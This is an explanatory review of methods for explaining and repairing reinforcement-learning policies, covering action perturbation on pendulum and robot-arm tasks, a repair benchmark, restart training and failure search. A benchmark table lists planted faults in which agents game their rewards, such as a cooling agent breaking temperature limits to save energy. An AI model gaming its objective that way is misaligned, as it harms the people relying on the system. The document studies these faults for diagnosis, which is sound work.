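In another experiment, Kekić and colleagues tested the normality penalty on smaller models with three variables, keeping the noise constant and varying the strength of the shifts. They trained with and without the penalty and averaged the results over 10 models at each strength. The table's middle column assumes a noise variance of 1, as in the larger test.

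| Variance of the shifts | Share of the variation in $Z$ due to shifts | Benefit of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | Minimal |
| 1 | 50% | Minimal |
| 0.1 | 9% | Substantial for both maps |

With weak shifts, the average of $Z$ barely changes from one sequence to the next, so a flexible map can more easily lower the loss in other ways. In this setting, the learned $Z$ had several peaks without the penalty, although the true $Z$ was normal. The penalty rules out such solutions but does not distinguish between solutions that are equally normal. In the example with the starting advantage, both versions of $Z$ are normal, and the pendulum's redundant angles and speeds give the same $Z$ whichever of them the map gives weight to.

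Even a unique solution may be hard to find. In the linear work, training a summary with two causes sometimes got stuck on a poor solution, so Kekić and colleagues started each run from 10 random sets of weights and kept the best. An analyst who fits a summary to a robot policy can also train on separate halves of the sequences and compare the results. It helps to compare the heatmaps as well as the values of $Z$ on the same test episodes, because two maps can agree on $Z$ and still look different. If the results disagree, that would show that the data do not settle the explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because weight decay can steer every run towards the same one of many equally good maps.

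## What the method found in a pendulum and a table-tennis robot

Kekić and colleagues tried nTCR on two control tasks that the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover, so their findings need support from other evidence. An analyst also needs to know whether each finding depended on changing the policy's actions or would have shown up in ordinary episodes.

### Two pendulum policies

Kekić and colleagues trained two pendulum policies, A and B, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, with its standard settings. Training each policy for 1 million steps took about 50 minutes on a workstation processor. For each policy, they then ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 sequences of torque shifts. They perturbed the first 75 steps of each episode and counted the rewards from the other 125.

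The shifts seem large relative to the torque limit of 2, although the slides describe them as small. The axis of the omega heatmaps runs from −7.65 to 7.51. If these are the most extreme of the 7.5 million shifts drawn, the standard deviation was about 1.45, because the largest of that many normal draws lies a little over five standard deviations from zero. With shifts of this size, a policy that requests no torque would still end up at the limit on about one step in six. The pendulum has therefore been heavily disturbed by step 75, and its later return partly measures how well the policy recovers.

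### Policy A: worse from the left

The tau map for Policy A separates two groups of episodes. $Z$ is high when the pendulum starts at the lower right and swings clockwise, down through the bottom and up the left side. It is low when the pendulum starts at the lower left and swings anticlockwise.

To check this, Kekić and colleagues compared average rewards by starting angle. Pendulums that started between 45 and 135 degrees to the left of upright averaged −30.38, and those in the matching range on the right averaged −28.01. Each average has a standard error of 0.04, so the gap of 2.37 points is about 40 times its standard error. These figures must cover only the rewards after step 75, since a pendulum that falls from the side loses more than 30 points before it passes the bottom.

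The task is symmetric because reflecting the pendulum left to right and reversing the torque leaves the physics and rewards unchanged, and the starting angles are uniformly random. An optimal policy would therefore earn the same reward from both sides, so the gap is a fault of Policy A.

The fault is small because the gap is only 8% of the return, about what a hanging pendulum loses in a quarter of a step. The averages also do not show whether every start on the left goes slightly worse or one in fifty fails and loses an extra 120 points. A histogram of the returns would distinguish the two cases, which call for different repairs.

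The researchers also plotted the ten test episodes with the highest predicted return, all clockwise swings from the right, and the ten with the lowest, all anticlockwise swings from the left. Because the predictions come from the maps, this plot illustrates the maps but doesn't test them.

### What the linear version saw in Policy A

For comparison, the researchers fitted linear TCR, the earlier method of Kekić and colleagues, to the same episodes. In its tau map, the weights on the angle and the torque were erratic in the earlier steps and mostly negative in the later ones. The speed of rotation had almost no weight until a positive peak at the last step. The researchers conclude that linear TCR entirely missed the difference between the two swings.

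They read the negative weights as evidence that leaning away from upright and making large corrections go with low returns. A linear weight cannot express that, because it gives opposite scores to equal leans or corrections in opposite directions. A negative weight on the angle ranks a pendulum that leans right above an upright one, and an upright one above one that leans left.

If Policy A were perfectly symmetric, mirror-image episodes would have the same return but move a linear $Z$ by the same distance in opposite directions. There would then be no linear relationship between $Z$ and return. Consistently negative weights therefore suggest that the policy treats left and right differently, though they do not show that the anticlockwise swing is worse.

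The researchers don't explain the peak at the last step, but it may have a simple cause. The shifts can affect the counted rewards only through the angle and speed at the end of the perturbed steps, so one would expect weight there, as on the last variable in the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$.

The two versions may also differ because the torque shifts cannot change where the pendulum starts. As in the example with the starting advantage, the perturbations do not determine whether the starting side belongs in $Z$. The nonlinear fit appears to have included it, but another fit to the same data could leave it out.

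### Policy B: tipping over at the top

For Policy B, the omega map is more useful. It shows that shifting the torque towards negative values would raise the return, particularly near the end of the 75 perturbed steps.

The researchers then looked at the episodes and found a matching fault. Policy B does not reliably hold the pendulum upright. The pendulum tips over in the positive (anticlockwise) direction, and the policy then applies positive torque, which drives it through a full turn back to the top. The turn loses many points because the pendulum passes the bottom at high speed, where the penalty is about 16 points per step, 10 for the angle and 6 for the speed. A little negative torque before the pendulum had tipped far would have opposed the fall.

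Linear TCR led to the same correction. Its omega map also pointed to more negative torque, and its tau map had strongly negative weights on the torque at the start of the episode. The most practical result of the pendulum study therefore did not need the nonlinear maps, which use 128 bumps for each variable and step.

The direction of the correction is better supported than its timing. The policy has many steps to correct a shift at step 10 before the counted rewards begin, but almost none to correct a shift at step 75. Late shifts would therefore tend to have a larger effect on this return even if the policy needed the correction equally at every step. One way to check this is to move the perturbed steps, for instance to steps 50 to 125, and see whether the strongest colours move with them.

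Both policies had a fault that the researchers could confirm, so the study does not show how often the maps would suggest a fault in a policy that has none. Running the same analysis on a good, nearly symmetric policy would provide a comparison.

### A robot arm that returns table-tennis balls

The second task is much larger. Kekić and colleagues simulated a robot arm with four joints and eight artificial muscles, which contract or relax as their air pressure changes. A ball gun launches a ball, and the arm has to hit it back to the centre of the opponent's side of the table. The policy observes each joint's angle and speed, each muscle's pressure, and the ball's position and velocity. Each action changes the desired pressure of each muscle, so a shift to one action stays in the desired pressure until the policy removes it, whereas a shift to the pendulum's torque lasts a single step.

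The robot receives one reward, at the end of the episode:

$$R = \begin{cases} \max\left(1 - (d/3)^{3/4},\; -0.2\right) & \text{if the racket hits the ball} \\ -m & \text{if it misses} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the target and where the ball lands, and $m$ is the smallest distance between the ball and the racket during the episode, both in metres. This gives the following rewards.

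| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hit, lands on the target | 1 |
| Hit, lands 0.5 m away | 0.74 |
| Hit, lands 1 m away | 0.56 |
| Hit, lands 4 m away | −0.2 |
| Miss by 0.1 m | −0.1 |
| Miss by 0.5 m | −0.5 |

A near miss can thus score higher than a wild hit, and the single cause $Z$ has to represent both kinds of failure.

Training took 3 million steps and about 10 hours. The discount factor was 0.9999, so a reward at step 130 keeps 98.7% of its value. The return that the researchers analysed was therefore almost the same as the one the policy had learned to maximise. The two returns differ more for the pendulum, where the policy trained on the rewards of all 200 steps but the analysis counted only the last 125.

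### The early swing and the difficult balls

The clearest pattern is in joint 0, which swings the arm. In the tau map, high returns are associated with swinging the arm back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low returns with swinging it forward too early.

At the time of contact, angles near 45 degrees in joints 1 and 2 raise $Z$ most, and they hold the racket fairly high and far out. Larger angles, which bring the racket lower and closer to the robot's base, reduce $Z$ most. Returns are also lower for balls that travel towards the outer edge of the table and for balls that bounce close to the net.

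To check these patterns, the researchers plotted where 400 missed balls passed relative to the racket. More passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than the inner side. This agrees with the maps for joints 1 and 2, since a racket held higher and further out would have been closer to those balls.

The plot is weaker evidence about which balls are difficult. It shows only misses, so it does not give the miss rate for each part of the table. It also shows each ball's position relative to the racket, which depends on where the arm moved as well as where the ball flew. Comparing hit rates for balls that bounce near the net and those that bounce further from it would be a more direct test.

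Linear TCR again gave a partial explanation. It correctly identified when the outcome is decided, with its largest weights falling just before and during contact. The researchers argue that it cannot show which values of a variable lead to success. That is right for joints 1 and 2, because no linear weight can make a middle angle the best one, but it is less clear that this holds for the other findings. A negative weight on joint 0 before contact and a positive one at contact would describe a backswing followed by a forward swing, and a single weight can represent a trend towards the outer edge. For these patterns, the main advantage of the nonlinear maps may be that they are easier to read.

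The size of the effects is hard to judge. In the fitted summary model, the return rises by only 0.0013 for each unit of $Z$. The colour scales for the six variables on the slides go no higher than 0.01, and most stop at 0.0025 or less. If the colours are in units of $Z$ and come from the same fit, the maps describe a cause that hardly affects the return. Even with all six variables at the ends of their scales for all 150 steps, the predicted return would change by less than 0.004, while landing the ball 10 cm from the target lowers the return by 0.08.

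If the colours already include the factor of 0.0013, the same sum comes to about 2.8 points, which is plausible. The researchers do not report how much of the variation in the robot's returns $Z$ predicts, a figure that would settle the question.

### What the data cost

The analysis used far more simulated experience than the training did.

| | Pendulum (one policy) | Table tennis |
|---|---|---|
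| Steps in training | 1 million | 3 million |
| Training time | 50 minutes | 10 hours |
| Episodes for the analysis | 10 million | 10 million |
| Steps for the analysis | 2 billion | 0.9 to 1.35 billion |
| Analysis steps per training step | 2,000 | 300 to 450 |
| Processor time for those episodes | 150 core-hours | 3,400 core-hours |

The table-tennis figure is a range because episodes end sooner after a hit than after a miss. Each table-tennis episode took about 1.2 seconds of processor time, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the pendulum. On a real arm, ten million balls at one every five seconds would take more than a year and a half.

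Comparing steps overstates the burden somewhat, because training also spends time updating the network. The data for one pendulum policy took as much processor time as about 180 training runs if each run kept a single core busy, or fewer runs if each used several cores.

Much less data might have been enough for the torque correction. In the earlier hypothetical experiment with 10,000 episodes and a new sequence of shifts in each, the standard error of one step's effect was about half the effect. Under the same assumptions, running 100,000 sequences once each would reduce it to a sixth of the effect, and running each sequence 100 times would reduce it to 3%. An analyst who only wanted to know which way to push at each step could therefore use about 1% of the episodes. The tau map needs more data because it has 28,800 weights for the pendulum.

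### Which findings needed perturbed actions

Policy A's bias can be detected without perturbing its actions. The simulator draws the starting angle at random, so a comparison of average returns from the two starting sides is free of confounding. If the returns on each side have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 5,000 undisturbed episodes per side would make the gap of 2.37 four times its standard error. Each range of starting angles covers a quarter of the circle, so this takes about 20,000 episodes in total, or 0.2% of the number the researchers ran.

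Symmetry allows an even cheaper test. An analyst can start the pendulum at 100 degrees on the left, then at 100 degrees on the right with its initial speed reversed, and compare the two returns. One can also question the policy without running any episodes. In a symmetric task, it should satisfy

$$\pi(-\theta, -\dot\theta) = -\pi(\theta, \dot\theta)$$

and the states where the two sides differ most are the places to look for the fault. The analyst has to think of comparing left with right first, however. The tau map brought out that comparison without anyone specifying it, although a model fitted to ordinary returns and starting angles might have done so too.

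The tau map also gives no correction for Policy A. An omega map does not take the state as an input, so if the policy needs more torque one way when the pendulum swings clockwise and the other way when it swings anticlockwise, the two effects cancel.

The torque correction for Policy B is based on intervention. In ordinary episodes, positive torque follows the tipping, so it would be correlated with low returns even if it were the best response available by then. Once the pendulum has tipped far enough, finishing the turn may well be the quickest way back to the top. The random shifts are independent of the tipping, so the tipping cannot explain the improvement that follows negative shifts.

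Watching a few episodes would have revealed the tipping. The shifts add evidence that changing the torque in a particular direction would raise the return. The linear tau map's negative weights on early torque are weaker evidence, because the policy chooses its first torque in response to the starting angle, which no shift can change.

Perturbing the robot's actions contributed almost nothing to identifying the difficult balls, because the robot cannot affect the ball's flight before contact and the episode ends at contact. The ball gun's launches already vary, as the pendulum's random starts do, so an analyst could sort ordinary episodes by where the ball bounced and compare the hit rates. With 10,000 balls divided equally among four zones of the table, the standard error of each zone's hit rate would be at most one percentage point.

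Shifts to the muscle pressures can change only the step at which the ball's recorded data end and the zero padding begins. Late colours in the ball's heatmaps may therefore reflect a miss rather than a difficult ball.

The early forward swing falls between these cases. The arm's position depends on the policy's actions, so shifts to the muscle pressures provide evidence about the swing. But the policy also reacts to the ball, and a fast or awkward ball might cause both an early swing and a poor return. Fitting the tau map to perturbed episodes helps against this confounding but does not rule it out without the uniqueness guarantee.

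An analyst could test directly in the simulator whether the early swing causes failures by launching the same ball twice, letting the policy play normally the first time and delaying the forward swing by a few steps the second time. If the return improves for most of the balls on which the arm swings early, the early swing is a cause of failure. The omega map for the pressures could support the same conclusion, but the researchers base their account of the swing on the tau map.

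### Comparisons in the conference version

The ICLR 2026 version does not appear to add to this evidence. The abstract by Kekić and colleagues describes the same two control tasks and artificial causal models, and repeats the claim that the method can uncover behavioural patterns, biases and failure modes. The conference slides present the same pendulum policies and robot. Neither the abstract nor the slides mention a comparison with another group's explanation method, a policy retrained using the maps, or a study with human users.

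Linear TCR is therefore the only other explanation method compared, and the comparison uses heatmaps rather than scores. A rough comparison is also possible with a mask that Cheng and colleagues trained on a pendulum policy in another paper. That mask marked the steps near the upright position as important, and Policy B fails at those same steps. A mask does not show which way to correct the action, whereas both versions of TCR indicated more negative torque.

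## Whether the explanations help to repair a policy

The torque advice for Policy B shows what a developer might gain from an explanation, but Kekić and colleagues did not test whether following it repairs the policy. A direct test would give several developers the same faulty policy, some with an explanation and some without, and compare the policies they return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose such a benchmark, EvalXRL, in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. They have published its design and their predictions but have not yet run it.

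### A benchmark that scores repairs

Rachum and colleagues plan to introduce nine faults into three simulated tasks. The simplest, Treasure Grid, is a 6 × 6 grid with a large treasure worth 10, a small one worth 1 and pits worth −5.

| Task | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | Training clips the rewards, so large and small treasures count the same |
| Treasure Grid | A penalty per step makes it pay to hover near small treasures |
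| Treasure Grid | The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
| Treasure Grid | The large treasure is worth 1.5 instead of 10 |
| Data-centre cooling | The agent trained on summer weather but works in winter |
| Data-centre cooling | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high |
| Data-centre cooling | The agent saves energy from moment to moment by swinging the settings back and forth, and breaks the temperature limits |
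| Traffic lights | The agent trained on off-peak traffic but works at rush hour |
| Traffic lights | The agent switches the lights back and forth to raise the flow per second while queues grow |

Some of these faults come from a single wrong number. With a discount factor of 0.3, a treasure worth 10 that is three steps away counts for only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, less than a treasure worth 1 on the next square.

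A coding agent, a program in which a large language model writes and runs code, does the repairing. The default is Claude Opus 4.8 with little more than a command line. It can read the source code, run experiments, retrain the faulty agent and use the explanation method repeatedly, changing the method's settings as its suspicions change. A separate part of the system, which the coding agent cannot alter, then measures the repaired agent's performance $P_{\text{post}}$ and calculates

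$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance before the repair and $P_{\text{clean}}$ that of an agent without the fault. If these are 20 and 100 and the repaired agent reaches 80, the score is 0.75.

The main result for each method is its score minus the score of a coding agent that repairs the same fault with no explanation. If both score 80, the explanation has added nothing. In a second control, the coding agent receives a written description of the fault, so any remaining shortfall comes from the difficulty of the repair, not the diagnosis. Each combination of fault and method will have at least six runs.

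Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They have reason to include a strong baseline, because in ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model uses explanations to make predictions, none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation. A 2021 study was more encouraging. Explanations helped non-experts identify a flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, raising the success rate from 57% to 90%, but participants only had to find the flaw, not repair it.

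None of the seven planned explanation methods perturbs actions at random and relates the changes to the return. The closest are counterfactual analysis, which compares the agent's actions or rewards with alternatives along typical episodes, and AXIS, in which a language model queries a simulator about what would have happened otherwise. So even a completed first round would provide no direct evidence about masks, rankings of decisions or nTCR. To get that evidence, someone would have to package a random-perturbation method with documentation and tools that a coding agent can use, which the design allows.

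Action perturbation would probably help with only some of the nine faults. Shifting the cooling agent's actions might show that less cooling would raise the return, which is a usable correction, but it would not reveal the faulty sensor. In the grid where the large treasure is worth 1.5, the agent may be acting well for the reward it receives, so perturbing its actions would expose the fault only if the analyst scored the episodes with the intended reward.

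The coding agent's access to the source code also matters. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help with full access to the code is unlikely to help without it, but that argument is weaker for black-box methods. A developer who can read the discount factor in the code hardly needs a perturbation experiment to find it, but one with only a finished policy and a simulator may have no better option.

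### Restarting training from critical states

A repair experiment with an action-perturbation method does exist. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues use a mask, the network that learns where random actions do no harm, to decide where further training should begin. They repeat four steps:

1. With probability $p$, run the original policy for one episode, find the step that the mask rates as most important and reset the simulator to the state at that step. Otherwise, begin from a normal starting state.
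2. Let the agent act from there and record the rewards.
3. Add a bonus for unfamiliar states. A small network learns to predict the output of another network whose random weights never change. Its error is large in states it has rarely met, and the bonus is proportional to that error.
4. Update the policy with PPO.

The most informative control uses the same procedure but restarts from randomly chosen states that the policy visited. The table compares final rewards and includes ordinary further training with PPO as a second control. The last four tasks are security and driving applications. In the malware task, the reward is the percentage chance of evading a detector.

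| Task | Before repair | Further PPO training | Restarts from random states | Restarts from the mask's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
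| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

In the four simulated robots at the top, restarting from random states achieves 86% to 94% of the improvement, so the mask's choice of states adds little. In the four applications, random restarts achieve at most 42%, and in network defence they make the agent worse. The explanation matters more there, although the malware result is uncertain because the 8.9-point gap between random and chosen states is about as large as the standard deviation.

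Locating the right states is not enough for a good repair. The StateMask researchers had restarted training only from the critical states, and in the *RICE* tests this lowered the driving agent's reward from 10.30 to 7.62 and the network defender's from −23.64 to −26.98. Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, since an agent that trains from a narrow set of states can get worse in others. Their own method worked best when a quarter or half of the restarts came from critical states, and poorly when none or all did.

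They also offer a theoretical argument. For a repaired policy $\pi'$, the shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ has an upper limit of the form

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi'} \le O\left(\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\hat\pi}(s)}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average gain still available from one better action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last factor compares how often the best policy visits a state with how often $\hat\pi$, the policy that supplies the restart states, visits it. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where $\hat\pi$ spends 0.1%, the factor is at least 100. Cheng and colleagues argue that choosing states with the mask is like drawing them from a better policy, which should reduce this factor. They assume that a better policy always covers the best policy's states at least as well as a worse one does, and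 check this only in an example with two states. Reducing the upper limit on the shortfall also does not guarantee a smaller shortfall, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

The method needs a simulator that can reset to a chosen state and a policy that already reaches most of the useful states. If the policy explores very little, the mask has nothing useful to mark, and only the bonus for unfamiliar states helps. The mask may also mark a state in which the policy already chooses the best action, and the policy learns little from restarting there. PPO finds the better action in every case. The gains show that the mask found useful places to practise, but not what the policy was doing wrong there.

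### Searching for better actions

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the better actions themselves. They take a recorded stretch of an episode and search for another sequence of actions that starts from the same state, earns a higher return and differs as little as possible from the original. They measure the difference as

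$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $a'_t$ the alternative and $\delta$ a small positive constant that keeps the division stable. Because changes count relative to the original action, the measure discourages new actions where the policy did almost nothing. With $\delta = 0.01$, raising a torque from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.1 to $D$, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 10. For a policy that fails because it does nothing at a crucial moment, the smallest change by this measure may not be the most useful one.

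Dong and colleagues do not sample shifts at random. They train a new deterministic policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau') - \lambda D\right]$$

where $G(\tau')$ is the return of the new sequence and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the recorded actions. The new policy pays this price in one sum at the end of each stretch. Once trained, it can supply alternatives for many recorded stretches.

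In their example, a simulated diabetes patient receives insulin every three minutes for an hour. The total reward is 12.8 for the recorded doses and 13.7 for the best alternative. The alternative has a $D$ of 1.13, an average change of about 6% for each of the 20 doses. A doctor can also make some decisions in advance. In this case, the dose had to be 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL, and the search could change only the other doses.

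The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft has to land upright on a pad. A search succeeded if at least one of its alternatives earned more reward than the recorded stretch. The baseline ran the original policy again from the same state. The table gives success rates for landers trained under either one or three strengths of gravity.

| Method | One gravity | Three gravities |
|---|---|---|
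| Running the original policy again | 61% | 50% |
| Search over all actions | 81% | 82% |
| Search, with the original policy in charge whenever sideways speed is low | 65% | 54% |
| Search, with both controls at zero whenever sideways speed is low | 31% | 42% |

The original policy beat its own recorded return at least half the time, so these success rates partly reflect chance. The test set contained only 12 stretches of 20 steps each, so success rates of 81% and 61% correspond to about ten and seven successes, averaged over seven training runs. The single-gravity policy trained for only 3,000 steps, compared with 1 million for each pendulum policy, and a policy with so little training is easy to improve.

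In the diabetes simulator, all three versions of the search succeeded more often than the baseline. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, reports an overall success rate of "over 50–80%" of test cases. The last row of the table is below that range.

The result applies to one stretch of one episode, whereas random shifts estimate average effects over many episodes. The alternative may also change every action slightly, so it does not show which change mattered. An analyst could find out by restoring the original actions one at a time and checking when the gain disappears. The new policy is a possible repair, but Dong and colleagues scored it only on 20-step stretches, so its effect on whole episodes is unknown.

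### Perturbing a robot's next attempt

Random perturbation can also help a policy recover during use. In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm that fails tries again with the objects where the failed attempt left them, making up to five attempts in simulation. Its policy learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the perturbation is a shift intervention, which the robot applies with a set probability.

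Before each retry, the robot also adjusts the policy. A separate network estimates how promising each state is, and the method attributes the failure to the short runs of actions during which this estimate fell most. It then trains the policy for ten steps, which take up to three seconds in total, to favour other actions that the policy might have chosen and that the network scores higher. Like AIRS, this method identifies faulty actions without intervening, so it can pick a step after the real mistake. In one example, it picks the moment when the gripper pushes a can away, although the gripper may have approached the can badly some steps earlier.

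Hao and colleagues tested the parts separately on six settings, covering five tasks with between 3 and 20 demonstrations.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.0% |
| Retries with the unchanged policy | 68.3% |
| Retries with random shifts | 72.0% |
| Retries with the adjusted policy | 72.8% |
| Retries with both | 74.9% |

About two thirds of the total gain comes from retrying alone. Locating the failure helped a little, since blaming the whole attempt instead lowered the full method's result from 74.9% to 72.0%. The most useful finding for repairing a policy from an explanation is that identifying the wrong actions did harm when the policy was given no alternatives. A version trained only to avoid the blamed actions had a success rate of 61.3%, lower than retrying with no adjustment.

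The effect of more frequent shifts depended on the task. The figures below are success rates for the full method, with the policy adjustment on throughout.

| Probability of a shift | Door, 3 demonstrations | Lift, 5 demonstrations | Lift, 10 demonstrations | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 86.7% | 72.8% |
| 0.3 | 83.3% | 77.3% | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 74.9% |
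| 0.7 | 72.7% | 78.7% | 90.7% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 72.7% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 71.8% |

Constant perturbation helped most in Lift with 10 demonstrations and hurt most in Door, a longer task. Hao and colleagues suggest that a robot with too little noise repeats the same mistake on short tasks, while too much noise on long tasks drives it into situations its demonstrations never covered. Each figure averages three runs of 50 trials, and the runs varied widely. The fall of 14.6 points in Door and the rise of 7.3 in Lift are each only about 1.5 standard errors. The overall average also falls, rises, falls and rises again as the probability increases, so the apparent best value of 0.5 could be due to chance.

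Independent noise at every step makes a real arm jitter, which may damage it, so Hao and colleagues smooth the shifts over time. Smoothing would interfere with a diagnosis, which needs independent shifts. The researchers use the shifts only to find an action that works, and do not compare them with the outcomes.

### Safety shields and faulty motors

A developer can also leave a flawed policy unchanged and overrule it when necessary. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) take a finished policy and train two networks to estimate the future reward and the future penalty for breaking safety rules for each action in each state. They add both estimates to a graph that summarises the policy, in which points are groups of similar states and arrows are actions.

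The graph shows a developer where to test the policy. In the high-risk states, Shefin and colleagues forced the agent to take actions chosen by a second policy trained to cause accidents. This measures the worst that could happen, not the average effect of a random change. In a navigation task with obstacles, attacks at a rate of 50% reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. They repaired the policy with a *shield*, which lets a separate safety policy choose the action whenever the estimated risk of the original policy's action exceeds a threshold. The original policy needs no retraining, and the best of the shielded agents lost little safety under the same attacks.

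The shield's success is weak evidence for the explanation, because the shield uses the risk estimate and the safety policy but not the graph. Shefin and colleagues tested the graph on 270 people, who answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| What participants saw | Correct answers, agents without protection | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
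| The two estimates for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| A graph without the estimates | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| The graph with the estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, which are the ones that need repair. No participants in the study had to repair an agent.

Sometimes the fault lies in a component that carries out a different action from the one the policy chose, and not in the policy itself. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) considers such systems. The engineer knows the policy and has to work out how its actions were changed, which is the reverse of a perturbation experiment, where the changes are known and the policy is under study.

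In a deterministic environment, the engineer can run the simulator from each observed state with the action the policy would choose, then compare the result with the next recorded state. If the policy would push a cart to the right and the cart's next recorded state fits only a push to the left, the action failed at that step. The problem is harder if the environment or the policy involves chance, if some states are missing from the record, or if the fault comes and goes. A diagnosis that names only the faulty action is enough to replace a part, but one that also describes how the action fails would help in training a policy to cope with it.

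Natan and colleagues supply thousands of faulty runs from seven standard tasks, including CartPole and Pong, for testing diagnostic methods, but they do not test any methods themselves. Their distinction between a faulty policy and a faulty component, such as a motor, matters for any repair because retraining a sound policy would not fix a broken motor.

### Replaying altered steps in other agents

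Researchers have begun to use similar replays on language-model agents, which carry out a task step by step, often by calling software tools. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed run and lets the agent redo everything after it. A language model proposes several corrections for each step, such as a different tool or different inputs to the same tool. The method counts a step as responsible for the failure if at least one of these corrections makes the run succeed.

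This rule can give the wrong answer by chance if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns even with the original step. With five replacements that make no difference, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, so the method would usually identify a harmless step as the cause of the failure. The remedy is to rerun the original action as well, as a control. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), another method, ReplayRCA, makes this comparison after restoring the agent's situation.

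*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. To handle steps that affect the outcome jointly, it uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of other steps. It validates the method on artificial cases with known answers. Resampling from the same agent keeps the alternatives realistic, but it can miss a consistent mistake. If the agent chooses the wrong tool 95% of the time, resampling can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, even if the right tool always works.

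For robots that follow written instructions using camera images, *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) combines the replay with a repair. A coding agent studies a failed attempt, writes a program to take over the robot's movements and revises it after watching the result. In one failed grasp, the agent picked out step 30 as the cause, and its program realigned the gripper and lifted the bowl. The successful attempts can then be used to train the policy. The rescue proves that the failure was still avoidable at step 30, but not that step 30 caused it, because the same program might also have succeeded from step 35. Starting the takeover at successively later steps would show when the failure became unavoidable, and the decisions just before that point are the ones to examine first.

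## What perturbing actions cannot show

Most attempts to repair a policy begin with an observed failure, but a perturbation experiment may never produce the failure that matters most, or may produce it without revealing its cause. Some weaknesses come from the analysis. For example, opposite effects can cancel in an average, or several summaries can fit the same episodes equally well. Others come from the experiment itself, and reanalyzing the same episodes cannot remove them.

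### Failures that the episodes miss

A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 test episodes without failing, because $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the typical one fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as the training, about 300,000 episodes, would have had about a 7% chance of recording no falls.

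Rare failures also barely change averages. Kekić and colleagues ran 10 million episodes for each pendulum policy, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes would occur about 1,000 times. If each failure lowered its episode's return by 1,000 points, the average return would fall by only 0.1 points. The failures would also occur in only about 1% of the 100,000 sequences of shifts.

Small independent shifts mostly cancel, so the policy stays close to its usual path. Suppose a walking robot falls only if something pushes it to the left for 20 steps in a row. The chance that 20 independent shifts all point left is about one in a million. With 100,000 sequences, the chance that at least one has such a run starting at a given step is about 9%. Stronger noise does not make an unbroken run more likely, and it takes the policy away from its normal behaviour. An experimenter who suspects this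 weakness can test for it by holding the same shift for 20 steps.

Uesato and colleagues look for rare failures by choosing where episodes start. They train a network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from a starting condition $x$, such as the humanoid's first pose or the shape of the track in a driving simulator. Because the final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, the network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, including versions with random noise in their actions. To find a failure, they draw many starting conditions, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails. The table gives the median results for five agents per task.

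| Task | Failure | Episodes, random starts | Episodes, guided search | Time, random starts | Time, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | Falls | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the prediction network adds 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid.

The same network helps to estimate how often the agent fails. The researchers draw risky starts more often than they would normally occur, then weight the outcomes to compensate:

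$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t, \qquad q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

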